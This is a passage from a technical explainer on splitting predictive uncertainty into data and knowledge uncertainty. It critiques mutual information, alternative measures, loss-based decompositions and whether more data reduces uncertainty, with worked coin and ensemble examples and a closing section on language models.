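Tripling the disagreement hardly affects the familiar input, where there was little disagreement to begin with, but it removes most of the confidence on the unfamiliar one. The knowledge uncertainty of the unfamiliar input rises from 0.07 to 0.50 bits. Its data uncertainty falls from 0.56 to 0.45 bits, so c₂ affects both terms.

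In text classification with ensembles of fine-tuned language models, the method reduced the average surprise by up to 15 per cent compared with existing calibration methods. It also made prediction sets, which list enough classes to include the right one with a chosen probability, up to 20 per cent smaller. An ensemble of five models calibrated this way could outperform a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to fifty, which would cut the compute needed for predictions to about a tenth. The paper is a preliminary version, and more evaluations are under way.

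These gains in the quality of the averaged prediction suggest a better balance between the two terms. They don't show that each term follows its own source of uncertainty, because the method chooses both constants without measuring true noise or missing knowledge. The held-out examples normally resemble the training data, so the right amount of stretching for very different inputs remains a guess. No value of c₂ can create disagreement where all the members make the same mistake.

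### Gating by variance

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, change the members' predictions according to how much they disagree about each class. For a class with average probability p̄ and standard deviation s across the members, they compute a gate:

gate = 1 − e^(−p̄/(ks))

The gate is close to 1 when the average is large compared with the disagreement, and close to 0 when the average is small compared with it. The method multiplies each member's probability for a class by that class's gate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant k sets how strongly disagreement counts. The network learns a separate k for each class during training, so the members can adapt to the gate.

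For the four members at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.26 (dividing by three, as this method does). With k = 1, the gate is 0.90 for "dog" and 0.79 for "cat", and the average probability of "dog" rises from 0.60 to 0.63. With two classes, the members disagree equally about both, so the gate is always higher for the class with the higher average probability. Disagreement then makes the ensemble more confident, which is odd, although the result may differ with learned values of k or with more classes.

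Gillis and colleagues also propose a score for deciding when to trust a prediction. It compares the gap between the two leading classes with how much the members disagree about them. It ignores the other classes, on the grounds that disagreement about unlikely classes rarely affects the decision. The score doesn't require the gate, so it works with any existing ensemble.

They describe the resulting uncertainty estimates as competitive in quality with the best entropy-based measures, so the main advantage they claim is speed. The expected pairwise KL divergence compares every pair of members, which takes 90 comparisons for ten members and 9,900 for a hundred, whereas the new method's computation grows only in proportion to the number of members. But mutual information takes equally little computation, and so does the pairwise measure if one uses the equation given earlier, C minus the members'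 average entropy, which doesn't require comparing pairs.

The gate doesn't remove the built-in correlation either. After gating, Gillis and colleagues still divide total entropy into a data term and a knowledge term, so an input with low total entropy will have low values of both.

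## Is mutual information a good measure of ignorance?

The failures in the previous section might come from poor training or too few members. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also criticises the formula itself. This criticism applies even to an ideal learner with an exact posterior, so training more or better members would not answer it.

The paper starts from axioms, which are properties that a sensible measure of uncertainty should have. They concern beliefs about a probability, such as the coin observers' beliefs about the chance of heads. In plain words:

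- Total uncertainty, data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty are never negative.
- A learner who is sure of the exact probability has no knowledge uncertainty.
- Knowledge uncertainty and total uncertainty are highest when the learner considers every probability equally likely (the maximum rule).
- Spreading a belief out without changing its average raises knowledge uncertainty and total uncertainty (the spread rule).
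- Moving a belief towards even odds without changing its shape raises data uncertainty and total uncertainty (the centre rule).
- Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves knowledge uncertainty the same (the shift rule).

The spread rule and the centre rule each have a strict version, which requires a rise, and a weak version, which only rules out a fall.

### Two beliefs about a coin

Suppose one observer gives every possible chance of heads the same weight. As the previous section showed, the entropy split gives 0.28 bits of knowledge uncertainty and 0.72 bits of data uncertainty. Statisticians often use this uniform belief to express complete ignorance, so one might have expected knowledge uncertainty to make up nearly all of the total.

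A second observer knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. Each possible coin has zero entropy, so the data term is zero and the whole bit counts as knowledge uncertainty, which is the maximum for two outcomes. Yet this observer knows more than the first, because a single toss will reveal which coin it is.

The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the candidate models from their mean prediction, which is 0.5 for both observers. It is higher under the split belief because both candidates are as far from 0.5 as possible, while many candidates under the uniform belief are close to it. Similarly, five ensemble members at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover most of the range, but their mutual information is only 0.26 bits, so they would not trigger an alarm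 set at half a bit.

The uniform belief scores so low because mutual information measures only what the next toss would reveal. Under the split belief, the first toss gives 1 bit of information about the coin and later tosses give none. Under the uniform belief, the first toss gives only 0.28 bits, but seven tosses together give 1.03 bits. An observer with the uniform belief therefore has more to learn but learns it more slowly. The 0.28 bits is the right number for deciding whether to pay for one more toss, but it is a misleading measure of how little the observer knows.

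The uniform belief is part of the trouble, because it contains more information than it seems to. For example, it gives only a 10 per cent chance that the coin lands the same way more than 95 per cent of the time. An observer who really believes that should expect 0.72 bits of noise. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.44 bits of knowledge uncertainty. The score for "complete ignorance" therefore depends on which belief represents it.

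### Testing the axioms

Mutual information clearly breaks the maximum rule. It does not appear to break the spread rule, contrary to Proposition 4 of the paper.

Replacing each probability that the observer considers possible with a gamble that has the same mean spreads the belief without changing its average. For example, 0.5 might become 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chances. The averaged prediction stays the same, so the total uncertainty does too. But entropy is strictly concave, so by Jensen's inequality every such gamble lowers the average entropy, which is the data term. In the example, it falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits. Mutual information is the total minus the data term, so it rises and therefore satisfies even the strict version of the spread rule.

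The paper's example doesn't contradict this. In it, the belief changes from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to uniform. The average changes from 0.70 to 0.50, so the spread rule doesn't apply. The example is also supposed to show mutual information falling when it should rise, but it does rise, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

More fundamentally, the maximum rule and the strict spread rule contradict each other, so no measure can satisfy both. Suppose we start with the uniform belief and replace each probability θ with a gamble that gives 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The mean of this gamble is θ, so the change counts as a spread. It leaves half of the belief at 1 and half at 0, which is the split belief. The strict spread rule therefore requires the split belief to have more knowledge uncertainty than the uniform one, which is impossible under the maximum rule.

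The same contradiction undermines one of the paper's objections to entropy as a measure of total uncertainty. Entropy depends only on the averaged prediction, so it is 1 bit for both beliefs, which breaks the strict spread rule. The paper objects that the equal scores are strange because the observer with the split belief knows more, but the strict spread rule would give that observer the higher uncertainty score.

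The weak spread rule removes the contradiction, but the uniform and split beliefs must then have the same knowledge uncertainty. One measure that meets this requirement is the width of the range of probabilities the observer considers possible. The range is 0 to 1 for both beliefs, and its width doesn't change when the belief shifts. So the axioms can all be satisfied, but only by a measure that ignores how belief is distributed within the range. Mutual information depends on that distribution, so it fails the maximum rule.

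The shift rule is a fairer objection, although the paper's figures exaggerate the effect. The paper gives a knowledge uncertainty of 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Integrating the entropy curve gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, a rise of 11 per cent instead of a doubling. Mutual information still breaks the rule, and the effect is larger near 0 or 1, where a belief spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 has 0.068 bits. The paper adds that if location matters, the belief centred on 0.5 should have the higher score, because it puts more weight on nearly even odds.

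#### Ignorance and the sum

A measure that satisfied the maximum rule would also create a problem for the equation "total = data + knowledge". Before any data arrive, total uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If that maximum is 1 bit for both, the data term must then be zero, even for a fair coin, whose true noise is 1 bit. As the observer learned, the data term would rise towards the true noise.

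The paper therefore suggests treating total uncertainty minus knowledge uncertainty as a lower bound on the true noise. A bound better reflects what a completely ignorant observer knows. Such an observer can say only that the true noise is between 0 and 1 bit, while the usual formula gives a single figure of 0.72 bits. The alternatives are to let the two parts add up to more than the total or to measure them on different scales.

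### Other ways to measure disagreement

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, take the opposite view of the two beliefs. They imagine a machine with a button that lights either a red or a green lamp. They think someone who knows that the same lamp will light every time, but not which one, should have the maximum knowledge uncertainty. In their view, knowledge uncertainty should depend on how much the candidate models' predictions differ, regardless of how many candidates there are.

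They object that mutual information uses the averaged prediction as a substitute for the true model. For the machine, the average gives each lamp 50 per cent, although neither candidate predicts that. They prefer the expected pairwise KL divergence, which takes each candidate in turn as the possible truth and compares the others with it. This divergence is infinite for the split belief, because the candidate that is certain of red gives green zero probability.

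Schweighofer and colleagues accept the cross-entropy C, defined earlier, as the total uncertainty, so the total is still a sum of two parts. It can then exceed 1 bit for a question with only two answers. That makes sense for someone who will deploy one randomly chosen member, since a confident member may be badly wrong, but less sense for someone who will use the ensemble's average as the prediction.

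They tested how well each measure, computed on ImageNet classifiers, distinguishes ordinary test photographs from two other sets. One set contained photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, and the other contained natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Ensemble members | Outside classes, mutual information | Outside classes, pairwise | Difficult photographs, mutual information | Difficult photographs, pairwise |
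|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer sampled from an approximate posterior | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Last layer with dropout | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Ten separately trained last layers | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Ten complete networks of different designs | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The pairwise measure did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but its advantage was substantial only when the members shared everything except the last layer. With ten complete networks, the choice of formula hardly mattered. One possible reason is that, with a thousand classes, nearly identical members can still assign very unlikely classes probabilities that differ by large factors. The pairwise measure gives these differences more weight.

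Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded version, which replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares two members with their midpoint and can't exceed 1 bit. The average over all pairs is 0.5 bits for the split belief and 0.15 bits for the uniform one, so the order is the same as with the KL divergence.

#### Variance for each label

Another option is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) credits this idea to Sale and colleagues (2024). For each label, the knowledge uncertainty is the variance of the members' probabilities, and the data uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a member's probability for that label.

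Suppose one ensemble member gives "fox", "dog" and "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The variance between members is 0.04 for both "fox" and "dog" and zero for "cat". An operator can see from these variances that the members disagree about foxes and dogs but not about cats, which a single figure for mutual information would not show.

Variance satisfies the shift rule, because adding the same amount to every probability doesn't change it. But unlike mutual information, variance gives no extra weight to disagreements about rare events.

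#### Sets without weights

The most radical alternative is to represent ignorance with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that a learner considers possible, with no weights for how likely each one is. If a learner is completely ignorant about a coin, the set covers every probability of heads from 0 to 1. If the learner is certain that the coin is fair, the set contains only 0.5.

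Credal sets are appealing because they can represent an absence of belief. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the chances of events is quite different from knowing them to be equal. The same distinction applies to beliefs about the chances themselves. A uniform belief about a coin's bias might come from someone who knows nothing about the coin, or from someone who drew it from a bag in which every bias is equally common. The formula gives 0.72 bits of data uncertainty in both cases, but only the second person has good grounds for that average. A credal set can represent the two cases differently.

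The table compares the measures on several beliefs about the chance of heads. Mutual information and the pairwise measure are in bits.

| Belief | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Variance | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.250 | 1 |
| Either 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.600 | 0.090 | 0.6 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.4 |
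| Anything from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.4 |

Mutual information gives almost the same score to the uniform belief and to a belief split between 0.2 and 0.8, and variance scores the split belief slightly higher. The pairwise measure scores the uniform belief higher, but only the width gives it the highest possible score.

Width has serious weaknesses as a measure for ensembles. If 99 members predict 0.5 and one predicts 0.95, the width is 0.45. If half predict 0.3 and half predict 0.7, the width is only 0.4. One badly trained member can therefore produce a larger width than a real split between members, and adding members can never reduce the width.

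Sets are also hard to update. If the learner considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 possible, without weighting them, one toss that lands heads rules out only a chance of 0, and a thousand heads in a row rule out nothing more. A practical method therefore needs an extra rule for discarding probabilities that fit the data badly.

With three or more classes, even measuring the size of the set is difficult. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a finding that the set's volume works as a measure of knowledge uncertainty for two classes but is less meaningful for more. With three classes, all possible predictions form a triangle, and the set between the two members that disagreed about foxes and dogs is a line inside it. A line has no area, so the measured uncertainty would be zero however far apart the two members were.

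### Deriving the measure from a loss

Alamri and colleagues argue that choosing between these measures doesn't require axioms, because each measure follows from a choice of loss. The loss must be strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives a lower average loss than reporting any others. Gruber's thesis also derives uncertainty measures from proper losses and extends the approach to models that generate images, audio and text.

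Alamri and colleagues draw outcomes from a randomly chosen ensemble member, score the true probabilities p on them, and call the average loss the expected subjective risk. This reverses the usual evaluation, which draws outcomes from the world and scores the forecaster's probabilities. The expected subjective risk is high when members assign high probability to outcomes that hardly ever happen, so they see it as a test of how realistic a model is.

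With log loss, the score is the surprise log₂(1/p(y)). Averaging over members turns each member's probabilities into the averaged prediction p̄, so the expected subjective risk is the average surprise of someone who believes p when outcomes follow p̄. That equals the entropy of p̄ plus the KL divergence of p̄ from p. The entropy then splits in the usual way:

expected subjective risk = KL(p̄ ‖ p) + mutual information + average entropy of the members

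With squared loss, code the outcome y as 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" and score (p − y)². If y comes from a member with probability pₘ, the average score is (p − pₘ)² + pₘ(1 − pₘ). Averaging the first term over the members gives the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so

expected subjective risk = (p̄ − p)² + variance of pₘ + average of pₘ(1 − pₘ)

The last two terms are the label-wise measures. In both equations, the first term is the bias, the second is the usual estimate of knowledge uncertainty and the third is the usual estimate of data uncertainty.

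The measures treat shifts differently because, as Alamri and colleagues point out, log loss measures distance on a scale related to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches probabilities near 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is 1.69 long and the range from 0.45 to 0.85 is 1.94 long. Squared loss doesn't stretch the scale, so a shift doesn't change the distances. Alamri and colleagues also accept that the split belief has more knowledge uncertainty than the uniform one, because its models lie further from their mean.

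The argument explains mutual information's behaviour by treating it as the part of an expected loss that comes from disagreement. It doesn't show that mutual information measures ignorance, which is a stronger claim and harder to defend. The user still has to decide which loss fits the application, as in the earlier discussion of abstention.

#### The loss is not the only choice

It also matters whether outcomes come from the model or the world. If they come from the world and log loss scores the members, the variance term measures distances from the members' normalised geometric mean instead of their ordinary average. For the members at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, this term is 0.193 bits, while the mutual information is 0.163 bits. Under squared loss, the term is 0.05 in both cases.

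The pairwise measure is the sum of these two variances and the KL divergence between the two kinds of average. In this example, that is 0.163 + 0.193 + 0.004 = 0.360 bits. Alamri and colleagues call the last part a systematic gap and warn that it can make the measure high, or even infinite, without more real disagreement. But the gap can't explain every high value. With two members at 0.99 and two at 0.01, both averages are 0.5 and the gap is zero, yet the pairwise measure is 3.25 bits.

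The meaning of the disagreement term also depends on what the operator deploys. If the operator will pick one member at random, disagreement is uncertainty about which model will be in use. If the operator deploys the averaged ensemble as a single model, the predictions and the expected subjective risk stay the same, but the disagreement becomes part of that model's own entropy and would conventionally count as data uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues conclude that no formula measures knowledge uncertainty by its algebra alone.

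#### The term an ensemble can't compute

An ensemble can calculate the second and third terms from its own predictions, but the bias requires the true probability. For the members at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, two possible truths give:

| True probability of "dog" | Loss | Bias | Knowledge | Data | Expected subjective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Log (bits) | 0 | 0.163 | 0.808 | 0.971 |
| 0.2 | Log (bits) | 0.551 | 0.163 | 0.808 | 1.522 |
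| 0.6 | Squared | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | Squared | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

For each loss, the ensemble's data and knowledge terms are the same whatever the true probabilities are. If five networks all assign a 5 per cent probability of "dog" to an infrared image of a dog, the knowledge term is zero and the data term under squared loss is about 0.05, while the bias is 0.90. Under log loss, the bias is infinite, because the networks give "cat" a positive probability when its true probability is zero.

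Researchers disagree about whether the bias is part of knowledge uncertainty. The paper *Position* includes the bias because a better model would remove it, and therefore calls existing estimates incomplete. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues that takes the same view. The benchmark combines real tabular inputs with artificial targets, so the correct answers are known. In both papers, existing methods' estimates mostly followed the variance and responded only weakly to the bias.

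Alamri and colleagues consider this result unsurprising, because they regard the bias as a check against reality and not as a form of uncertainty. On either definition, an operator can estimate the bias only by comparing predictions with real outcomes.

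## Does more data remove knowledge uncertainty?

Kendall and Gal described knowledge uncertainty as uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* calls this the most cited definition in deep learning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual contrast: more data may reduce knowledge uncertainty, but no further information would improve on a prediction of 50 per cent for a fair coin. *JUCAL* suggests that each kind of uncertainty could even be defined by what can reduce it.

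A knowledge uncertainty of 0.28 bits means that more data would remove 0.28 bits of uncertainty on average, where the average is taken over the model's own beliefs. The amount removed in a particular case can be very different.

### A coin of unknown bias

An observer who starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely has 1 bit of total uncertainty about the next toss, of which 0.28 bits is mutual information. With unlimited tosses, he would learn the bias exactly, and his remaining uncertainty would be the entropy of a toss with that bias.

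| True chance of heads | Total uncertainty left (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Unlimited tosses remove none of the one bit of uncertainty if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin always lands heads. The average reduction over all biases, equally weighted, is 0.28 bits, so the figure would be right on average for coins drawn from a bag in which every bias was equally common. It is usually a poor forecast for a single coin, because only about a fifth of the coins in that bag would give a reduction between 0.18 and 0.38 bits.

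More data can even raise total uncertainty. A fair coin lands heads on its first three tosses one time in eight. The observer then gives heads a probability of 80 per cent. His total uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and he expects further tosses to remove 0.12 bits of it, which is the mutual information. But as tails come up in later tosses, his total uncertainty rises to 1 bit. His predictions have improved, because he was too confident after the first three tosses.

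### Expected uncertainty reduction

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* builds a definition of reducible uncertainty from a decision and a loss, rather than from the entropy split. The uncertainty under a given set of beliefs is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve. When the task is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, the best action is to predict the mean, and the uncertainty is the variance. When the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the outcome, the best action is to state one's actual beliefs, and the uncertainty is the entropy.

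The next step is to ask how this quantity would change after m new observations:

expected uncertainty reduction = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after m new observations

The average covers the observations the real process would produce, including the effect of any decisions about what to measure. Letting m grow without limit divides the current uncertainty into a reducible part and an irreducible part. This division depends on the loss, the learning method and how the data are gathered. It doesn't require an ensemble, because it only compares a model's predictions before and after further training.

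Nobody can calculate the true value in practice, because nobody knows what observations the real process would produce. Researchers usually simulate them from the model's own predictions instead, and often approximate the retraining too. Both approximations tend to get worse as the number of new observations, m, grows. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data and paying less attention to the split between data and knowledge uncertainty under infinite data.

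### Why BALD can still choose useful data

BALD, which selects examples for labelling by mutual information, uses a simulated estimate of this kind. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that if unlimited data would single out one parameter setting, mutual information is the estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy with the lowest expected squared error under the model's own beliefs. If those beliefs are far from the truth, the estimate can be far from the actual reduction.

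A simulation of fair coin tosses compared the estimated reduction in total uncertainty with the true long-run reduction after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tosses. The estimate could be far off after few tosses, but the error disappeared as the predictions approached the true odds. For example, with a uniform prior, the estimated reduction after one toss (the mutual information) is 0.20 bits, but unlimited further tosses would increase total uncertainty by 0.08 bits.

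In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, models learned more from the examples that BALD chose than from those with the highest total uncertainty. This success is harder to explain given that total uncertainty was usually a better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty than mutual information, which BALD uses to choose examples.

Their explanation is that active learning adds only a few labels at a time, so the short run matters more. Mutual information also estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the parameters, and in the coin experiment it did this more accurately. With the uniform prior, the first toss of any coin, fair or two-headed, reduces uncertainty about the coin's bias by 0.28 bits. That figure is wrong only as a forecast of how predictable the coin will eventually become.

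Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that this holds in all settings. Some parameters hardly affect the predictions that matter, so learning about parameters is not quite the goal. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing examples for their effect on predictions did even better.

### When only different data help

The coin observer's problem was that his beliefs didn't match the coin. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows that training data can fail to remove knowledge uncertainty even when the beliefs are right and the Bayesian calculation is exact.

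A simple version of its example uses two coins. The silver coin is known to be fair. The gold coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. All the training data are tosses of the silver coin, and the task is to predict a toss of the gold one.

The total uncertainty about the gold toss is 1 bit. Someone who knew which kind of gold coin it was would have no uncertainty about the toss, so the data uncertainty is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. The silver tosses follow the same odds whichever kind the gold coin is, so the mutual information is still 1 bit after a million of them, but it falls to zero after one toss of the gold coin.

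From this the paper proves that two common statements are incompatible, namely that knowledge uncertainty equals the mutual information and that it is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The one bit of uncertainty about the gold coin is knowledge uncertainty under the first statement but must be data uncertainty under the second, even though the formula gives zero data uncertainty and a single toss of the right coin would resolve it.

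The paper's solution is three categories: data uncertainty, knowledge uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and knowledge uncertainty that only data from another source would remove. The uncertainty about the infrared dog from the first section belongs largely in the last category. Ten thousand more daylight photographs might reduce it less than a few hundred infrared ones. An operator can't tell from a single number for knowledge uncertainty which kind of data to collect.

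#### How much the proof assumes

The proof is sound, but it takes "more training data" to mean only further draws from the same source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that "additional information" can reduce knowledge uncertainty, and a toss of the gold coin is additional information, so the example doesn't contradict their definition. The paper accepts that the two statements agree if data may come from anywhere, but argues that researchers use the narrower meaning in practice. They validate an estimate of knowledge uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method has that shrinkage built into its formula.

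That is a reasonable answer, but the paper's criticism of active learning is weaker. If the pool of unlabelled examples includes a toss of the gold coin, BALD scores that toss 1 bit and every silver toss zero, so it correctly chooses the gold toss. BALD fails only when every toss in the pool is silver.

The contradiction is also exact only if the training data never include the gold coin. If one toss in a thousand is of the gold coin, the expected knowledge uncertainty after n tosses is 0.999ⁿ bits, which is 0.90 bits after 100 tosses, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.0001 after 10,000. More of the same data would eventually remove this uncertainty, but most of it remains after 100 examples.

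The example also assumes that tosses of the silver coin provide no information about the gold coin. Real inputs are rarely so unrelated. What a network learns about the shape of a dog from daylight photographs may help it with infrared ones. The paper offers a test that can reject this assumption but can't confirm it, because a very slow decline in knowledge uncertainty looks the same as no decline. The test also requires the exact mutual information, which researchers can calculate for artificial problems but not for an ordinary trained network.

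#### Can more data increase knowledge uncertainty?

The same paper claims that adding ordinary training data can increase knowledge uncertainty. Its experiment used two candidate descriptions of a smooth curve, which agreed where the training points lay and differed beyond them. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information for a prediction outside that region rose by about 25 per cent.

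The paper calls such data harmful, which is misleading. For an exact Bayesian whose beliefs are right, new data never raise total uncertainty on average. If knowledge uncertainty rose, data uncertainty must have fallen by at least as much.

The rise also depends on defining knowledge uncertainty as only the uncertainty about which of the two descriptions is right. Uncertainty about the curve's actual shape, which extra points do reduce, goes into the data term. If knowledge uncertainty also included the shape, the data term would contain only the fixed measurement noise, and knowledge uncertainty couldn't rise on average.

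### A new input can turn one kind into the other

Data uncertainty can sometimes be reduced. Suppose a factory buys parts from many suppliers, half of which deliver only faulty parts and half only sound ones. A model that isn't given the supplier's name learns that half of all parts are faulty. After thousands of examples, it has 1 bit of data uncertainty about each new part and almost no knowledge uncertainty.

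Adding the supplier's name to the input removes the uncertainty for suppliers with recorded deliveries. For a part from a new supplier, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is now knowledge uncertainty, and testing one other part from that supplier would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap along one feature but separate completely when a second is added.

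An uninformative input can also increase knowledge uncertainty. Suppose the model receives the colour of the box instead, with ten equally common colours that have nothing to do with faults. If it learns the fault rate separately for each colour, it has a tenth as many examples for each. With 1,000 examples in all, knowledge uncertainty about a new part rises from about 0.0007 to 0.007 bits, while data uncertainty stays at 1 bit. *JUCAL* also predicts that knowledge uncertainty will grow when new features add little useful information.

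The survey's remark that no further information would help predict a fair coin toss is therefore true only if the inputs are fixed, as the high-speed camera example in the first section showed. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

### Certain and wrong

More data can also remove knowledge uncertainty while making predictions worse, if the model class does not include the true model. Suppose an observer of a fair coin considers only two possible chances of heads, 20 per cent and 90 per cent, and gives them equal weight at first. Her averaged prediction is 55 per cent, close to the true 50 per cent, and her knowledge uncertainty is 0.40 bits.

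After 20 tosses with ten heads, Bayes' rule favours the 20 per cent account by 315 to 1. With more tosses, she becomes certain of it, because it fits a fair coin less badly than the 90 per cent account does. Her knowledge uncertainty falls to zero, but her prediction is now 20 per cent, and its average extra surprise compared with the true odds has risen from 0.007 to 0.32 bits per toss. More tosses won't correct this error. Haußmann and colleagues say that only a wider model class or better assumptions can reduce errors of this kind.

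Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the problem almost disappears for large neural networks, because they are flexible enough to represent nearly any relationship. *Position* replies that a network that can represent the true relationship may still not learn it. Training on a limited dataset requires some preference for simpler solutions, such as the one imposed by weight decay, and that preference can bias every ensemble member in the same direction. The ensemble's disagreement doesn't include this shared error. More data should reduce it, so it is less permanent than the error of an observer who has ruled out the right answer.

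*Position* therefore advises users to treat estimates of knowledge uncertainty as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, and to check separately for shared errors using held-out data or expert judgement. This is sensible advice for ensembles, which often miss some of the reducible uncertainty, but the estimate can also be too high. For the fair coin with a uniform prior, the estimate is 0.28 bits even though the reducible uncertainty is zero.

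The world can also change after training. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) retells the old example of a turkey that is fed every morning until the holiday. After 300 mornings, a turkey that began with a uniform prior over the chance of being fed would put the probability of food the next day at 99.7 per cent, and its knowledge uncertainty would be 0.002 bits. That second figure is correct if the odds are the same every morning, but it doesn't account for the possibility that they change.

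### What the distinction is still good for

These objections apply to the claim that knowledge uncertainty is reducible in general. Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend a narrower claim, that once the inputs, possible outcomes, model class and data source are fixed, knowledge uncertainty depends mainly on the number of training examples. With enough examples, a sound learning method finds the best model in the class. The uncertainty left in that model's predictions is the data uncertainty for this setting, and it equals the true noise if the class contains the true model.

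*JUCAL* gives the practical version of this defence: more examples or better modelling assumptions reduce knowledge uncertainty, and more detail about each example reduces data uncertainty. Less noisy measurements reduce both. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 readings with a noise variance of 4. Its data uncertainty about the next reading is 4, and its knowledge uncertainty is about 0.04. With an instrument whose noise variance is 1, these fall to 1 and 0.01.

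Others would abandon the distinction between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. The ICLR Blogposts article *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* finds that popular definitions of the two directly contradict each other, and Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the distinction with their decision-based account. Dropping it makes less practical difference than it sounds, because either way, anyone who calls an uncertainty reducible has to specify which data would reduce it and for which model.

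An operator can also measure the benefit of more data by training the model on half of the examples, then on all of them, and comparing the average surprise on held-out labels. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.50 bits, doubling the data removed 0.10 bits, and a further doubling will often remove somewhat less. This comparison uses real outcomes instead of the model's uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't depend on the prior or on how much the members disagree. But it measures only the benefit of more data from the same source. To find out what infrared pictures would add, the operator has to label a small batch of them, train on some and test on the rest.

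## Does the decomposition carry over to language models?

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so the entropy split works for a single token as it does for a classifier. Users usually care about a whole answer, though, and the split is harder to apply to one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, far too many to sum over. The model also gives probabilities one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. And many sequences mean the same thing, so a model can spread its probability over dozens of wordings of one answer.

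### From tokens to sentences

Malinin and Gales dealt with the first two problems in their 2020 study of translation and speech recognition, which also introduced the reverse measure. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprise is the sum of their surprises. This would make long sentences look more uncertain than short ones, so they divide by the number of tokens.

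Total uncertainty can be estimated in two ways from sentences that the ensemble generates. The sampling estimate averages the surprise of the tokens that appear. The chain-rule estimate averages the entropy of the prediction at each position, which also takes into account the tokens that could have appeared but didn't. Both approach the right value as the number of sampled sentences grows, but they can differ a lot for one sentence. Suppose that at some point in a recording the ensemble gives "fifteen" a probability of 90 per cent and "fifty" 10 per cent. The entropy there is 0.47 bits whichever word appears in the transcript, while the surprise is 0.15 bits for "fifteen" and 3.32 bits for "fifty".

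The choice of uncertainty estimate affects how well errors can be found. With ten English-to-German models, the prediction-rejection ratio was 46 for the sampling estimate of total uncertainty, 28 for the chain-rule estimate, and 29 for the best measure of knowledge uncertainty. With six speech-recognition models on clear audiobook recordings, the best ratios were 66 for total uncertainty and 61 for knowledge uncertainty. The ratios were lower for translation partly because the quality measure counts words shared with a reference translation, so a good translation that uses other words can get a low quality score.

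Total uncertainty was also better at finding individual wrong tokens in transcripts. On the same recordings, flagging tokens by the surprise of the chosen token gave a precision of 36 per cent, averaged over thresholds, compared with 33 per cent for mutual information. Flagging tokens at random would give about 4 per cent.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs gave a different result. The table compares the sampling estimates of total uncertainty and of the reverse measure by AUROC.

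| Task | Unfamiliar input | Total | Reverse measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Harder audiobook recordings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speech recognition | Meetings | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Speech recognition | French speech | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English-to-German translation | Transcripts of spoken English | 0.74 | 0.75 |
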